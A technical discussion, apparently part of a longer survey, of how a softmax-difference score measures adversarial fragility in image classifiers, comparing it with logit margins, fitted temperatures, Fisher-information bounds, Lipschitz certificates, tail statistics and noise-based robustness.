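Saturation is a more likely explanation for most of this than greater robustness. Xuan and colleagues favor robustness and argue that attacking at temperature 1 leaves the gradients intact, but on the transformer, raising the temperature to 10 increased accuracy by 89 points under PGD and by only 0.2 under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Even the smaller gains on ResNet-50 are doubtful. At temperature 1, PGD made the network misclassify every image, while their Carlini-Wagner attack failed on 19% of them, so the 37.32% may also be much too high.

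On the ResNet-50 trained at 100, R would probably be close to 1 on almost every image under PGD. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack it would be close to 0 on more than half of them.

### Flat regions of confident error

A large D usually means that the attack has gone well past the decision boundary. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, studied what the network is like there. They measured sharpness, meaning how strongly the loss curves when the weights of the last layer change. For one image it is

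sharpness = ‖w‖² · Σ p_j(1 − p_j) · Σ φ_i²

where w is the last layer's weights, φ is the features that enter it and p is the softmax output. The middle factor is large when the network is undecided and almost zero when it is confident, whether or not it is right.

They followed this quantity through 10 steps of PGD at 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 network. It rose to a peak at the decision boundary and then fell almost to zero as the attack reached a region they call the "Uncanny Valley", where the network was confidently wrong. They report consistent results on three other architectures and on CIFAR-100.

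A value of D near 1 tends to be stable, because the softmax is saturated there and extra attack steps hardly change q. For the same reason, D doesn't measure how far into the saturated region the attack has gone.

The network's wrong answer is also stable there. Scoring the attacked image as if it were an original, with a small enough budget, could give an R close to 1.

Walter and colleagues also tested the rescaling example on a real network by multiplying the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50. They reused the images from a weak L2 attack that left 90.33% of images correctly classified. At large factors, the loss hardly increased for most images. For a typical image that did cross the boundary, the loss stayed almost constant for many steps and then rose steeply, as a score does when it approaches a binary measure of whether the label flipped.

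The theory connecting sharpness to changes in the input gives bounds that aren't meant to be tight, and its argument that the last layer determines the curvature of the whole network doesn't hold for transformers.

### Logit differences and normalised margins

One remedy is to skip the softmax and measure how much the attack lowers the logit margin, which is the original top class's logit minus the highest other logit. The margin becomes negative if the attack flips the label. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) uses the logit margin to estimate the input margin. The table compares D with the fall in logit margin and two scale-free alternatives.

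| Measure | Confident image, factor 1 | Confident image, factor 16 | Near-tie image, factor 1 | Near-tie image, factor 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax difference (D) | 0.335 | 0.039 | 0.047 | 0.664 |
| Fall in logit margin | 1.8 | 28.8 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| Share of margin lost | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Fall in difference of logits ratio | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The fall in the logit margin doesn't saturate, and rescaling a network's logits never changes which of two images has the larger fall. But the fall grows in proportion to the logits, so it is even less suitable than D for comparing networks. It also has no upper limit, so one extreme image can dominate an average. A fall from 40 to 30 gets the same score as a fall from 9 to −1, although only the second flips the label.

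Dividing the fall in margin by the clean margin removes the effect of output scale. The ratio is above 1 exactly when the label flips. But it becomes huge when the clean margin is close to zero, so a trivial change to a nearly tied prediction can get the worst score in the set.

The difference of logits ratio, which Croce and Hein designed as an attack objective, divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Without their minus sign, the confident image's ratio falls from 0.50 to 0.07. In attacks on 43 networks, the ratio was up to 21% better than the plain logit margin and never more than 5% worse. However, it depends heavily on the third-highest logit, which is a problem when it is used as a score. For logits of 4, 2 and 0 the ratio is 0.50, but for 4, 2 and 1.9 it is 0.95, although the top probability is lower. It is also undefined with only two classes.

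These two scale-free measures rank the confident image and the near-tie image in opposite orders, so removing the scale doesn't settle what the score should measure.

Shafahi and colleagues' ratio ε_L is also scale-free, because any factor multiplies both the margin and the gradients, and it is measured in the same units as the perturbation. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it predicted that 54.97% of images would survive an attack of size 8/255, and about 56% did. The attack probably took a single step, since Mądry and colleagues' network had similar accuracy under FGSM but about 10 points less under 20 steps of PGD. On MNIST, where the budget is much larger, the ratio predicted that 56.73% would survive, but about 95% did. The ratio estimates the distance to a flip from the clean image alone, so it doesn't compare softmax outputs before and after an attack.

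### A temperature fitted on clean data

The remaining option keeps D but first puts every network on a comparable scale. The evaluator sets aside some clean labelled images and, for each network, finds the temperature T that minimises the average of −ln p_y on those images, where y is the true class and p is the softmax of the logits divided by T. The evaluator then divides both the clean and attacked logits of every image scored on that network by the same T.

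Fitting T separately for each network exactly cancels a pure rescaling of the logits. If one network's logits are always 16 times another's, its fitted T is also 16 times as large, and the two networks get the same D on the same inputs. Using the same T for both would not correct the difference in scale.

The method has several costs:

- If a program uses the network's probabilities as they are, D at the fitted temperature describes different outputs from the ones that the program acts on.
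- When the network classifies every fitting image correctly, a smaller T always lowers the loss. T then goes to zero and D turns into the label flip. On an easy dataset such as MNIST, a handful of mistakes may determine T.
- A less accurate network gets a lower confidence after fitting, so its top class has less probability to lose. A network with 74% accuracy could look more robust than one with 94.5% for this reason alone.
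- A single number can't correct differences between individual images. Seguin and colleagues ranked the images in each CIFAR-10 class by confidence. Ordinary and adversarially trained networks placed 11.8% of images more than half the list apart, compared with about 1.1% for two adversarially trained networks.
- The fit uses only clean images, so it doesn't make the probabilities on attacked images accurate.

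For comparing networks, the fitted temperature is still the best of these options, because it keeps D between 0 and 1 and removes the arbitrary part of the scale. The flip rate needs to be reported with D, since a network fooled on every image can still have a modest D. Repeating the calculation at half and twice the fitted temperature shows which pairs of images change order with the scale, and it takes almost no extra compute because the logits are already stored.

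## Can the score rank examples by fragility?

For a fixed network, attack and output scale, whether D ranks images correctly by fragility depends on what "fragile" means. If it means that the output can move far within the budget, D ranks them correctly by definition, as long as the attack finds the worst perturbation. But people often mean that a small change is enough to flip the image's label. The input margin measures this, and D doesn't always agree with it. No known published study has compared the two image by image, so any estimate of how well their rankings agree has to come from theory and studies of similar scores.

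### Very small perturbations

For a tiny perturbation δ, the KL divergence from the clean output to the attacked one is approximately

KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, where F = Jᵀ( diag(p) − ppᵀ )J

J holds the gradients of the logits, with one row per class and one column per pixel value. The matrix diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. F is called the Fisher information matrix, and *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (2018) identifies it as the curvature of the divergence at the original image. The formula has no term proportional to δ because the slope of the divergence is zero there.

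Jδ lists the change in each logit, and δᵀFδ is the variance of those changes, weighted by each class's clean probability. In the worked example with clean logits of 4, 2 and 0, the attack changed the logits by −1, 0.8 and 0.2. The variance is 0.35, so the formula gives 0.17 nats. The true divergence was 0.26 nats, because the attack was too large for the approximation to be accurate.

Under an L2 budget, the worst direction is the eigenvector of F with the largest eigenvalue, λ. The largest divergence is then about ½λε², and Pinsker's inequality limits D to about ½ε√λ. F has 3,072 rows and columns for a CIFAR-10 image, but computing λ takes little computation because F has the same nonzero eigenvalues as a 10-by-10 matrix with one row and column per class. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) uses this shortcut to create attacked images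 for training.

A large λ is a warning sign, as *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue* (2019) argued. It doesn't follow that a small λ means safety. When the softmax is saturated, p is almost 1 for one class and 0 for the rest, so diag(p) − ppᵀ is almost zero and F vanishes with it:

λ ≤ 2 · max pₖ(1 − pₖ) · ‖J‖²

where ‖J‖ is the most that J can stretch a perturbation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, give a similar bound. (Theirs lacks the factor of 2, but with two classes whose logits have opposite gradients, λ is exactly the value on the right.) They propose λ, averaged over a dataset, as a measure of robustness that needs no attack, and they interpret the small λ of a confident prediction as a sign that the region around the image is stable and robust.

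The score can badly misrank examples by fragility. In a two-class problem, for example, a network's logit margin might fall at a steady rate as the attacker moves away from each of two images. The margin might start five times higher on one image than on the other but fall ten times faster.

| | Shallow image | Steep image |
|---|---|---|
| Clean logit margin | 2 | 10 |
| Fall in margin per unit of distance | 1 | 10 |
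| Distance to a label flip | 2 | 1 |
| Largest eigenvalue (λ) | 0.105 | 0.0045 |
| Approximate KL at distance 1.5 | 0.12 | 0.005 |
| True KL at distance 1.5 | 0.17 | 5.0 |
| D at distance 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.99 |

The steep image's λ is 23 times smaller, although its label flips at half the distance. The approximation understates this image's KL divergence by a factor of about 1,000. D at a realistic budget ranks the images correctly because the attack moves the image that full distance, which takes it out of the saturated region.

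Zhang, Li and colleagues report a strong correlation between their measure and vulnerability to attack across several architectures and datasets. They also use upper bounds on ‖J‖ to rank four architectures, from DenseNet121 (least robust) to the vision transformer ViT-B-16 (most robust), and say that their experiments largely agree with this ranking. But a measure that ranks whole networks well can still rank the confident images within each network incorrectly.

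### When D and the input margin agree

If the margin instead falls at the same rate on every image, the attack lowers every logit margin by the same amount, say 4, and D depends only on the clean margin.

| Clean logit margin | Input margin, as a share of the budget | Label flips | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | Yes | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.76 |
| 3.5 | 0.875 | Yes | 0.59 |
| 6 | 1.5 | No | 0.12 |
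| 8 | 2 | No | 0.02 |

D perfectly separates the images that flip, which all score above 0.48, from those that keep their label, which all score below it. It ranks the images that keep their label in the right order, but not the images that flip. An image that flips at an eighth of the budget gets the same D as one that needs seven-eighths of it, and an image halfway between them gets the highest D. This happens because the softmax curve is steepest around zero, so D peaks when the attack takes the margin from +2 to −2.

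A smaller budget would correct the order here because fewer labels would flip. But it would also bring D closer to the local theory, which fails on images like the steep one. An evaluator can avoid this tradeoff by computing D at several budgets, or by using D to rank only the images whose labels don't flip and the input margin to rank the rest.

In this idealised network D is also unnecessary, because the clean logit margin gives the correct order without any attack. D helps rank images only to the extent that the margin falls at different rates for different images.

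### Cheaper scores

Several other scores can rank images, and most of them cost less than D.

| Score | What it measures | Needs an attack | Order can change with logit scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax difference (D) | Shift in the output within a fixed budget | Yes | Yes |
| Input margin | Smallest perturbation that flips the label | Yes | No |
| Logit margin | Lead of the top logit on the clean image | No | No |
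| Clean top probability | Confidence on the clean image | No | Yes, with three or more classes |
| Average-case robustness | Share of noisy copies that keep the label | No | No |
| Object Texture Intensity | Texture of the main object in the picture | No | No |

Clean top probability uses only p, so evidence that it predicts fragility well or badly is not evidence about D.

### Margin consistency

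The logit margin is a strong competitor on networks trained to resist attacks. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if sorting images by logit margin gives the same order as sorting them by input margin. They prove that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every attack budget, some threshold on the logit margin separates the images that can be flipped from those that can't.

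They tested 32 robust networks, 19 on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100, each on all 10,000 test images. To estimate each input margin, they ran a minimum-norm attack with no limit on the perturbation. As a check, they compared the share of correctly classified images with a margin above 8/255 to the robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The two differed by 1.3 points on average for CIFAR-10 and 0.48 for CIFAR-100.

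Their main statistic is Kendall's τ, the share of image pairs that the two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. On 30 of the 32 networks, τ was between 0.68 and 0.85. At τ = 0.75, the scores agree on the order of seven out of eight pairs. The logit margin was also good at detecting images that an attack can flip at 8/255. On those 30 networks, a randomly chosen vulnerable image has a smaller logit margin than a randomly chosen robust one 93 to 98% of the time. A threshold that catches 95% of the vulnerable images also flags 12 to 33% of the robust ones.

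The other two networks did much worse.

| Network | Robust accuracy | Kendall's τ | Robust images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, 2020 | 41.4% | 0.28 | 82.6% |
| Xu and colleagues, 2023 | 63.9% | 0.43 | 83.4% |

Both networks came from training methods that try to enlarge the input margins directly. The second is among the most robust of the CIFAR-10 networks tested, so high robust accuracy doesn't guarantee that the logit margin will rank images well. Ngnawé and colleagues also found no relation between robust accuracy and ranking quality across the other networks. For the two exceptions, they used 5,000 training images to train a small separate network to predict the input margin from the last layer's input features. This raised τ to 0.57 and 0.62, and cut the share of robust images flagged to 51% and 33%.

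Their explanation is that most robust networks roughly preserve distances when mapping images to these features, at least in the direction of the decision boundary. The logit margin approximates the distance to the boundary in feature space, so it also reflects the distance in pixels. On ordinary networks, an attack with the usual budget can flip the prediction on almost every image, so the question hardly arises. The study also leaves open whether the relationship holds on images from other sources, or on images an attacker has designed to have a misleading logit margin.

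The logit margin is a demanding baseline for D. Computing it takes a single run of the network, while a good estimate of D takes hundreds or thousands. Anyone who proposes using D to rank examples by fragility on robust networks should show that it adds information the logit margin doesn't provide.

### Robustness to random noise

In *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju define a different measure, average-case robustness, as the probability that an image's predicted class stays the same when Gaussian noise is added to the image. If this probability is below 1, an adversarial perturbation exists, and the lower the probability, the more common such perturbations are.

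With two classes and a flat decision boundary, the probability is

Φ( r / σ )

where r is the L2 distance to the boundary, σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of about 5.5 in a CIFAR-10 image, but only about 0.1 of that points toward or away from the boundary. An image at a distance of 0.2 therefore keeps its label in 97.7% of noisy copies, even though the noise is 28 times as long as the perturbation that an attacker would need.

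In this simple case, average-case robustness and the input margin rank images identically. The rankings can differ when the boundary is curved or several classes are nearby, because two images at the same distance from a boundary can then have very different fractions of misclassified inputs around them.

The direct way to estimate the probability is to classify about 10,000 noisy copies per image. Han and colleagues instead fit a flat boundary for each competing class, using the average logits and gradients of a few noisy copies. Five copies were enough, which cut the time for 50 CIFAR-10 images from an hour and 41 minutes to 41 seconds on an ordinary processor.

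They then tested whether the clean softmax output could replace their estimator. The softmax output uses the gaps between logits but ignores the gradients, so it misses how quickly each gap can close. In theory, it matches a version of their estimator only in a linear model where all the gaps close at the same rate. The two were not strongly correlated on an ordinary ResNet-18. The correlation was higher on networks they had made more robust by penalizing large input gradients, but they still call it "mild".

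In another test, they took the 25 highest-scoring and 25 lowest-scoring images in each class and trained a small network to tell the two groups apart from the pictures. It classified 92% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly when the images were ranked by average-case robustness and 58% when they were ranked by clean softmax probability. For CIFAR-100, the figures were 74% and 55%. This shows that robustness to noise is easier to recognize from an image than confidence is, but it doesn't show that confidence predicts robustness badly. The CIFAR-10 test also used only about 50 images, so 58% is hard to distinguish from guessing.

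In the margin consistency study, a clean score that takes just as little compute did well. The apparent conflict with these results may arise because the two studies used differently trained networks, and one measured the worst perturbation while the other measured typical noise. They also used different clean scores. With many classes, two images can have the same logit margin but very different top probabilities, depending on how much probability the remaining classes share.

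### Image attackability

Some researchers treat fragility, which they call attackability, as a property of the image, but they define it in different ways. Raina and Gales (2023) measured it as the size of the smallest perturbation that changes a stand-in network's prediction, then trained a detector to recognise attackable images for unseen networks. Karunanayake and colleagues used the share of near-zero entries in the loss gradient. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, used the reciprocal of the size of the smallest perturbation to human-readable attributes inside the network, such as the shape of a bird's beak, rather than to pixels.

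*OTI* proposes Object Texture Intensity, a measure computed from the image without a classifier. Liang, Liu and Pun find the main object with a separate program, run an edge filter over the image, add up the absolute filter values inside the object, and divide the total by the size of the image. A low value means a small or weakly textured object, which should be easier to attack. They reason that such objects are harder to classify and so lie closer to a decision boundary, and that strong texture helps to withstand the fine-grained patterns typical of adversarial perturbations.

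To test this, they sorted the 50,000 ImageNet validation images by the measure, created attacks on one network and tried them on eight others at an L∞ budget of 10/255. For the 10% of images with the lowest values, the success rate was 13.39 percentage points higher on average than for randomly chosen images. The difference was 12.24 points when the target networks were adversarially trained, and 6.79 points for targeted attacks at 16/255. All results come from a single run.

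Part of this gain may come from ordinary mistakes rather than the attack. Their success rate counts every image the target network gets wrong after the attack, including any it already got wrong before, and the authors say that small, low-contrast objects are harder to recognise in the first place. Counting only images that the target first classified correctly would show how much of the gain remains.

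Still, Han and colleagues saw something similar under random noise. Their least robust images tended to have neutral colours and objects that blended into the background, while the most robust ones had bright, contrasting objects. Features of the picture probably affect fragility, but a score that ignores the network can't explain why the same picture is fragile for one network and robust for another.

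### Clean confidence as a confounder

A study of the causes of fragility could use D as its outcome and test whether D rises with some property of each image or network. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) already reports a similar outcome and finds that attacks on compressed images cause larger output shifts than attacks on the original pixels with the same nominal budget.

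The score D depends on clean confidence by construction, which is a problem for ranking examples by fragility. The top class can't lose more probability than it had. D can exceed that loss because other classes can lose probability too. If the attack moves all the probability to class k, D is exactly 1 − pₖ, where pₖ is the clean probability of class k.

In a hypothetical two-class problem, object size affects only clean confidence, which is 0.99 for large objects and 0.60 for small ones. A strong attack makes the classifier nearly certain of the wrong class on every image, so D is about 0.99 for large objects and 0.60 for small ones, and large objects appear to cause fragility. A weak attack that lowers every logit margin by 0.3 flips no labels, but D is about 0.003 for large objects and 0.07 for small ones, so small objects appear to cause fragility. The correlation between object size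 and D changes sign with the strength of the attack, and neither result shows anything about object size beyond its effect on clean confidence.

Comparisons between networks have the same problem. At the confidence levels Salvatore and colleagues report, an ordinary network would look about 0.3 more fragile than a robust one even if attacks reduced the top class's probability to zero on both.

Random attack failures add noise to the ranking and weaken every correlation. But attacks fail more often on very confident images, which adds another bias. Any property associated with high confidence may seem to protect an image when the attack has only failed to find the damage. The ceiling on D is also a problem, because the differences among images with a D above 0.95 are tiny and mostly reflect the clean output.

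### Controls for a study that uses D

The simplest control is to compare images only with others that had almost the same clean output. The clean logit margin is better for this than the top probability, because when the softmax saturates, images with very different margins have nearly the same top probability. With more than two classes, the runner-up's probability should match too.

Matching can also remove a real effect. If weak texture makes an image fragile by moving it closer to the decision boundary, it also lowers the logit margin, so comparing images with equal margins hides that part of its influence. A study should therefore report the correlation with and without matching. The matched result shows whether D contains information that the clean output lacks.

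To estimate how much of the ranking is noise, the evaluator runs the whole attack twice with different random starts and correlates the two sets of scores. If that correlation is 0.64 and the errors are random, even a perfect predictor of the true D can't be expected to correlate with either set at more than 0.8, the square root of 0.64. But both runs may miss the same perturbation, so at least one repeat should use a different kind of attack.

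Rank correlations such as Kendall's τ suit D better than ordinary correlations, because they don't assume that a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 means as much as one from 0.8 to 0.9. They need a confidence interval, because τ varies by chance with the images sampled. If two scores are unrelated, τ will usually fall between −0.13 and 0.13 on 100 images, and within about ±0.013 on 10,000. Resampling the images gives an interval for one network, but it doesn't cover differences between networks. A study with only three or four margin-consistency results could easily have missed the two exceptions found among the 32.

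The most direct way to test D as a ranking would be to measure D at one budget, then find the input margins with a separate minimum-norm attack. If D and the clean logit margin together predict the input margin better than the logit margin alone, the attack used to compute D is worth running.

### Two explanations of fragility from 2026

Two recent explanations of adversarial examples use other outcome measures. *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's output. It shows that a network's robustness can be as low as 1/√d of the best possible, where d is the number of input values. This fraction is about 1/55 for CIFAR-10 images and 1/388 for 224×224 ImageNet images.

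The idea goes back to *Trust but Verify* (2019), which argued that a classifier becomes fragile when it compresses its input into a few features before deciding. In a toy case that shows where √d can come from, one class has its centre at +1 in every coordinate and the other at −1. A classifier that uses all d coordinates puts the boundary at a distance of √d from each centre. A classifier that uses only one coordinate also classifies both centres correctly, but its boundary is at a distance of only 1 from each.

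This theory predicts distances, so the input margin tests it directly. D is a less direct test because, in the toy case, its value at a given budget depends on how steeply the logits change with the one coordinate, which the theory doesn't cover. An evaluator could plot D against ε and check whether the whole curve moves to smaller budgets as d grows, but only after putting the networks on a common output scale.

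Exponential misalignment, the explanation of Salvatore and colleagues, has a closer connection to D. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that it assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they estimate that these sets extend in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, whereas natural images of a class vary in only about 20. A set that fills almost the whole space lies close to every image, so a small perturbation can reach it. (The one-coordinate classifier fits this picture too, since its answer stays the same along all the directions that it ignores.)

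They tested two predictions on 18 networks. Networks with higher robust accuracy had sets of lower dimension, and random noise images were farther from the low-dimensional sets. Even the most robust networks had an effective dimension of about 250. The same measure gave 3,060 for the ordinary network and about 10 for natural images.

The 0.9 threshold brings back the problem of output scale, because rescaling a network's logits would change which inputs meet it. Robust networks are usually less confident, so the threshold also selects much more extreme inputs on them. Robust accuracy is a good outcome for testing this theory because it doesn't depend on output scale. If D replaced it, both correlated quantities would depend on that scale, which could by itself produce a correlation.

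D could still test one part of the theory better than label flips do. A flip only requires the attack to cross a decision boundary, but the theory concerns regions where the network is confident. If an attack reaches the perceptual manifold of class k, D must be at least 0.9 − pₖ. So if the network originally gave class k almost no probability, a D below about 0.9 proves that the attack didn't reach that manifold.

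The dimensions also differ between classes within one network. Of the networks whose samples Salvatore and colleagues show, the most robust has an effective dimension of 80 for deer and 140 for horses. An evaluator could attack the same images toward each class in turn and check whether D is larger for the classes with higher-dimensional sets. Every comparison would use the same clean images and logit scale, leaving only the clean probability of the target class to match.

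## What can the score say about safety?

People could use a high R for a photograph to support three claims, which need very different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| This attack moved this prediction little | The outputs before and after the attack |
| No perturbation within the budget would move it much | A mathematical proof |
| The system is safe to use | Evidence about the inputs it will meet, the mistakes it makes, what they cost, and how people might attack it |

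A measured R is an upper bound, so on its own it supports only the first claim. Comparisons between models can also mislead. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, warn that accuracy under attack may rank models in the wrong order, because some models were trained against the same kind of attack that the evaluator uses.

### Certificates for a stated budget

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, define a certificate as a radius around an input within which the classifier provably keeps its label. One way to get it uses the network's Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the network can stretch distances. If two inputs are a distance s apart, their logits are at most L · s apart. For L2 distances, the certified radius is

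radius = logit margin / (L√2)

The √2 appears because the smallest change to the logits that closes the margin lowers the top logit by half the margin and raises the runner-up by the same amount, which is an L2 change of margin/√2. For a network with L = 1 and a logit margin of 0.4, the predicted label therefore stays the same under every perturbation up to 0.283, or about 72/255. Calculating this requires running the network once, without an attack.

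A small, known L is hard to get. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives a valid bound, but it is usually too large to be useful. For example, ten layers with a constant of 3 each give a bound of 59,049. Designers therefore build each layer with a constant of 1, often from matrices that rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. They also have to train for large margins, or the certificates will be correct but close to zero. Brau and colleagues point out that even a large margin gives no certificate if L is unknown.

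The same constant limits the softmax difference:

D* ≤ tanh( √2 · Lε / 4 )

This is because D is the largest change in the total probability of any group of classes. A group's log-odds (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the rest) can change by at most √2 times the L2 change in the logits, and so by at most √2 · Lε. A shift of s in the log-odds changes a probability by at most tanh(s/4), and this maximum is reached when the probabilities before and after the shift are equally far from one half, on opposite sides.

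With L = 1 and ε = 36/255, the bound is 0.05, so R* is at least 0.95 on every image, including those the network misclassifies. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises L to 10 and the bound to 0.46, but the certified radius for the label stays the same because the margin also grows tenfold. A guarantee about R therefore has the same weakness as a measured R, because a network can get either one by giving every class nearly the same probability.

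*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing as the best current methods for L2 budgets. Randomised smoothing uses noisy copies of the image, as does the certificate of Li, Wang and colleagues. It works with any network, but it has to run the network many times per image, and its guarantee holds only with a stated probability.

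*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports some of the strongest results so far for Lipschitz networks. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and can certify at the stated L2 budget. The CIFAR-10 network was also trained on synthetic images.

| Dataset | Accuracy on unaltered images | L2 budget | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 57.0% | 36/255 | 41.2% |
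| ImageNet | 41.0% | 1 | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 36/255 | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 108/255 | 55.8% |

The two ImageNet rows come from separately trained networks with about two billion parameters. The best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison reached 14.2% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a budget of 1.

These budgets are small. If every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image changes by the same amount, an L2 radius of 108/255 covers changes of less than about 1.9/255 each, whereas the usual L∞ budget allows 8/255. The method also excludes standard transformers, because their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

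### Averages and the worst inputs

An evaluation usually covers many inputs, and the average score can hide the results on the ones that matter. Suppose an evaluator attacks two models on the same 100 inputs.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.3 on all 100 | 0 on 80, 0.9 on 20 |
| Label flips | 0 | 20 |
| Mean R | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 5th percentile of R | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Lowest R | 0.70 | 0.10 |

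Model Y has the better mean R, but an attacker who can choose the input will pick one of the 20 fragile ones and succeed every time. An attacker who can't choose the input would still succeed against model Y one time in five. The same attack never flips a label on model X. Averaging over inputs makes the attacker look weaker, and Carlini criticized DEEPSEC for averaging over attacks, which has the same effect.

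Reporting a low percentile of R works in this example, but a percentile can miss a smaller group of fragile inputs. If model Y had only four fragile inputs, its 5th percentile would be 1.00, but the mean of its five worst scores would be 0.28, low enough to show the problem. In finance, the average over the worst part of a distribution is called conditional value at risk (CVaR).

The worst scores depend heavily on which inputs the evaluator tested. If 1% of all inputs are fragile, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them, while an attacker may be able to search through millions. And if the attack fails on a fragile image, that image gets a high R and drops out of the worst group. Even so, the mean of the worst 5% and 1%, the lowest R, the flip rate and the number of inputs tested are together much more informative than mean R.

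### Confidence thresholds

Model X can also cause harm. If an attack lowers its top probability from 0.95 to 0.65 on every input, a program that sends doubtful predictions to a person, like the one described earlier, would send all 100. An attacker could overwhelm the reviewers this way without changing any predicted labels.

The strongest case for a continuous score comes from systems that act at a threshold other than the point where the label flips. Suppose a luggage scanner has two classes, "weapon" and "no weapon", and sounds an alarm when the probability of a weapon is at least 0.10, because missing a weapon costs far more than opening a bag. A bag with a weapon in it gets these outputs:

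| | Weapon | No weapon | Top class | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.30 | 0.70 | No weapon | Yes |
| After the attack | 0.05 | 0.95 | No weapon | No |

The attack got the weapon through. Counting label flips doesn't detect this, because the top class is the same in both rows. Robust accuracy doesn't detect it either, because the top class was already wrong before the attack. D is 0.25, so R is 0.75.

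The attack has to lower the probability of a weapon by more than 0.20 to silence the alarm, so D must exceed 0.20. A proof that D* is at most 0.20 would guarantee that the alarm still sounds for this bag. The Lipschitz network's bound of 0.05 would be more than enough if the alarm used the same unscaled probabilities.

But a large D doesn't show that the alarm failed. If an attack raised the probability of a weapon from 0.30 to 0.55, D would again be 0.25 and the label would flip, but the alarm would still sound. An attack that maximises D would probably raise the probability in this harmless way, because it can rise by 0.70 but fall by only 0.30. An evaluator of this scanner should attack the probability of a weapon directly and record whether it crosses 0.10, with D as a supplement.

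Rankings can be even more sensitive. Suppose a website sorts posts by the probability that they break its rules, and moderators read the top 500. An attacked post can change places with an unaltered one only if D is at least the difference between their probabilities. If hundreds of posts near the cutoff have probabilities within 0.01 of each other, an attack with a D of 0.01, and so an R of 0.99, could move a post past all of them.

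### Random perturbations

D* measures the effect of the worst perturbation within the budget. Some researchers argue that this is the wrong risk to measure when nobody is attacking the system. They prefer probabilistic robustness, which is the share of random perturbations that leave the label correct.

For *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues trained 229 models on seven datasets and measured both kinds of robustness. The table gives some of their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last two columns give the average probabilistic robustness of the images the network initially classified correctly. The noise changes each colour value by up to 0.03 or 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1.

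| Training | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| Random noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| CVaR over random noise | 89.91% | 0.0% | 98.67% | 68.27% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |

The ordinary network kept the right label under almost 98% of small random perturbations, although AutoAttack fooled it on every image. Training with random noise improved resistance only to noise, while adversarial training improved resistance to both noise and attacks. In most of the researchers' experiments, adversarial training beat the methods designed for random noise even on random noise. They cautiously propose a "bold hypothesis" that there may be little practical need for separate methods. But adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 11 points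 here, and its robustness carried over less well from training images to test images.

A high percentage under noise isn't necessarily reassuring. At 99.63%, about one random perturbation in 270 still causes a mistake. A classifier processing 30 camera images a second, each with independent noise of this kind, would make a mistake about every nine seconds.

*How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (Rossolini, 2026) measures how far a successful attack is from typical noise. Rossolini attacked 2,000 ImageNet images on four ordinary networks. For each attack, he drew random noise, added a push of strength κ in the attack's direction, and rescaled the result to the size of the original perturbation. The directional risk is the share of 256 such draws that cause a mistake. At κ = 0 the noise is purely random, and as κ grows it approaches the attack.

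His reference value for κ is the fourth root of the number of input values, about 19 for ImageNet. At that strength the noise is still almost random, with an average cosine of about 0.05 between its direction and the attack's. The table gives the results for ResNet-50 at an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Success rate | Risk at reference κ | κ needed for 25% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 3.1% | 165 |
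| FGSM | 90.9% | 14.4% | 33 |
| Directional noisy attack | 99.5% | 17.8% | 26 |

Rossolini's directional noisy attack averages gradients over noisy copies of the image to look for broad regions of error. PGD succeeded on every image, but mostly by finding very narrow regions that noise would rarely hit, while the much weaker FGSM found broader ones. So the strongest attack gives the best estimate of D*, but its success rate is a poor guide to the risk from noise. The networks in this comparison had no adversarial training, so the gap may differ for robust ones.

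Clean confidence was also more useful under noise than under attack. At κ = 5, the network had classified most of the images with a risk close to 100% with low confidence. By κ = 50, these images included many that it had classified with high confidence.

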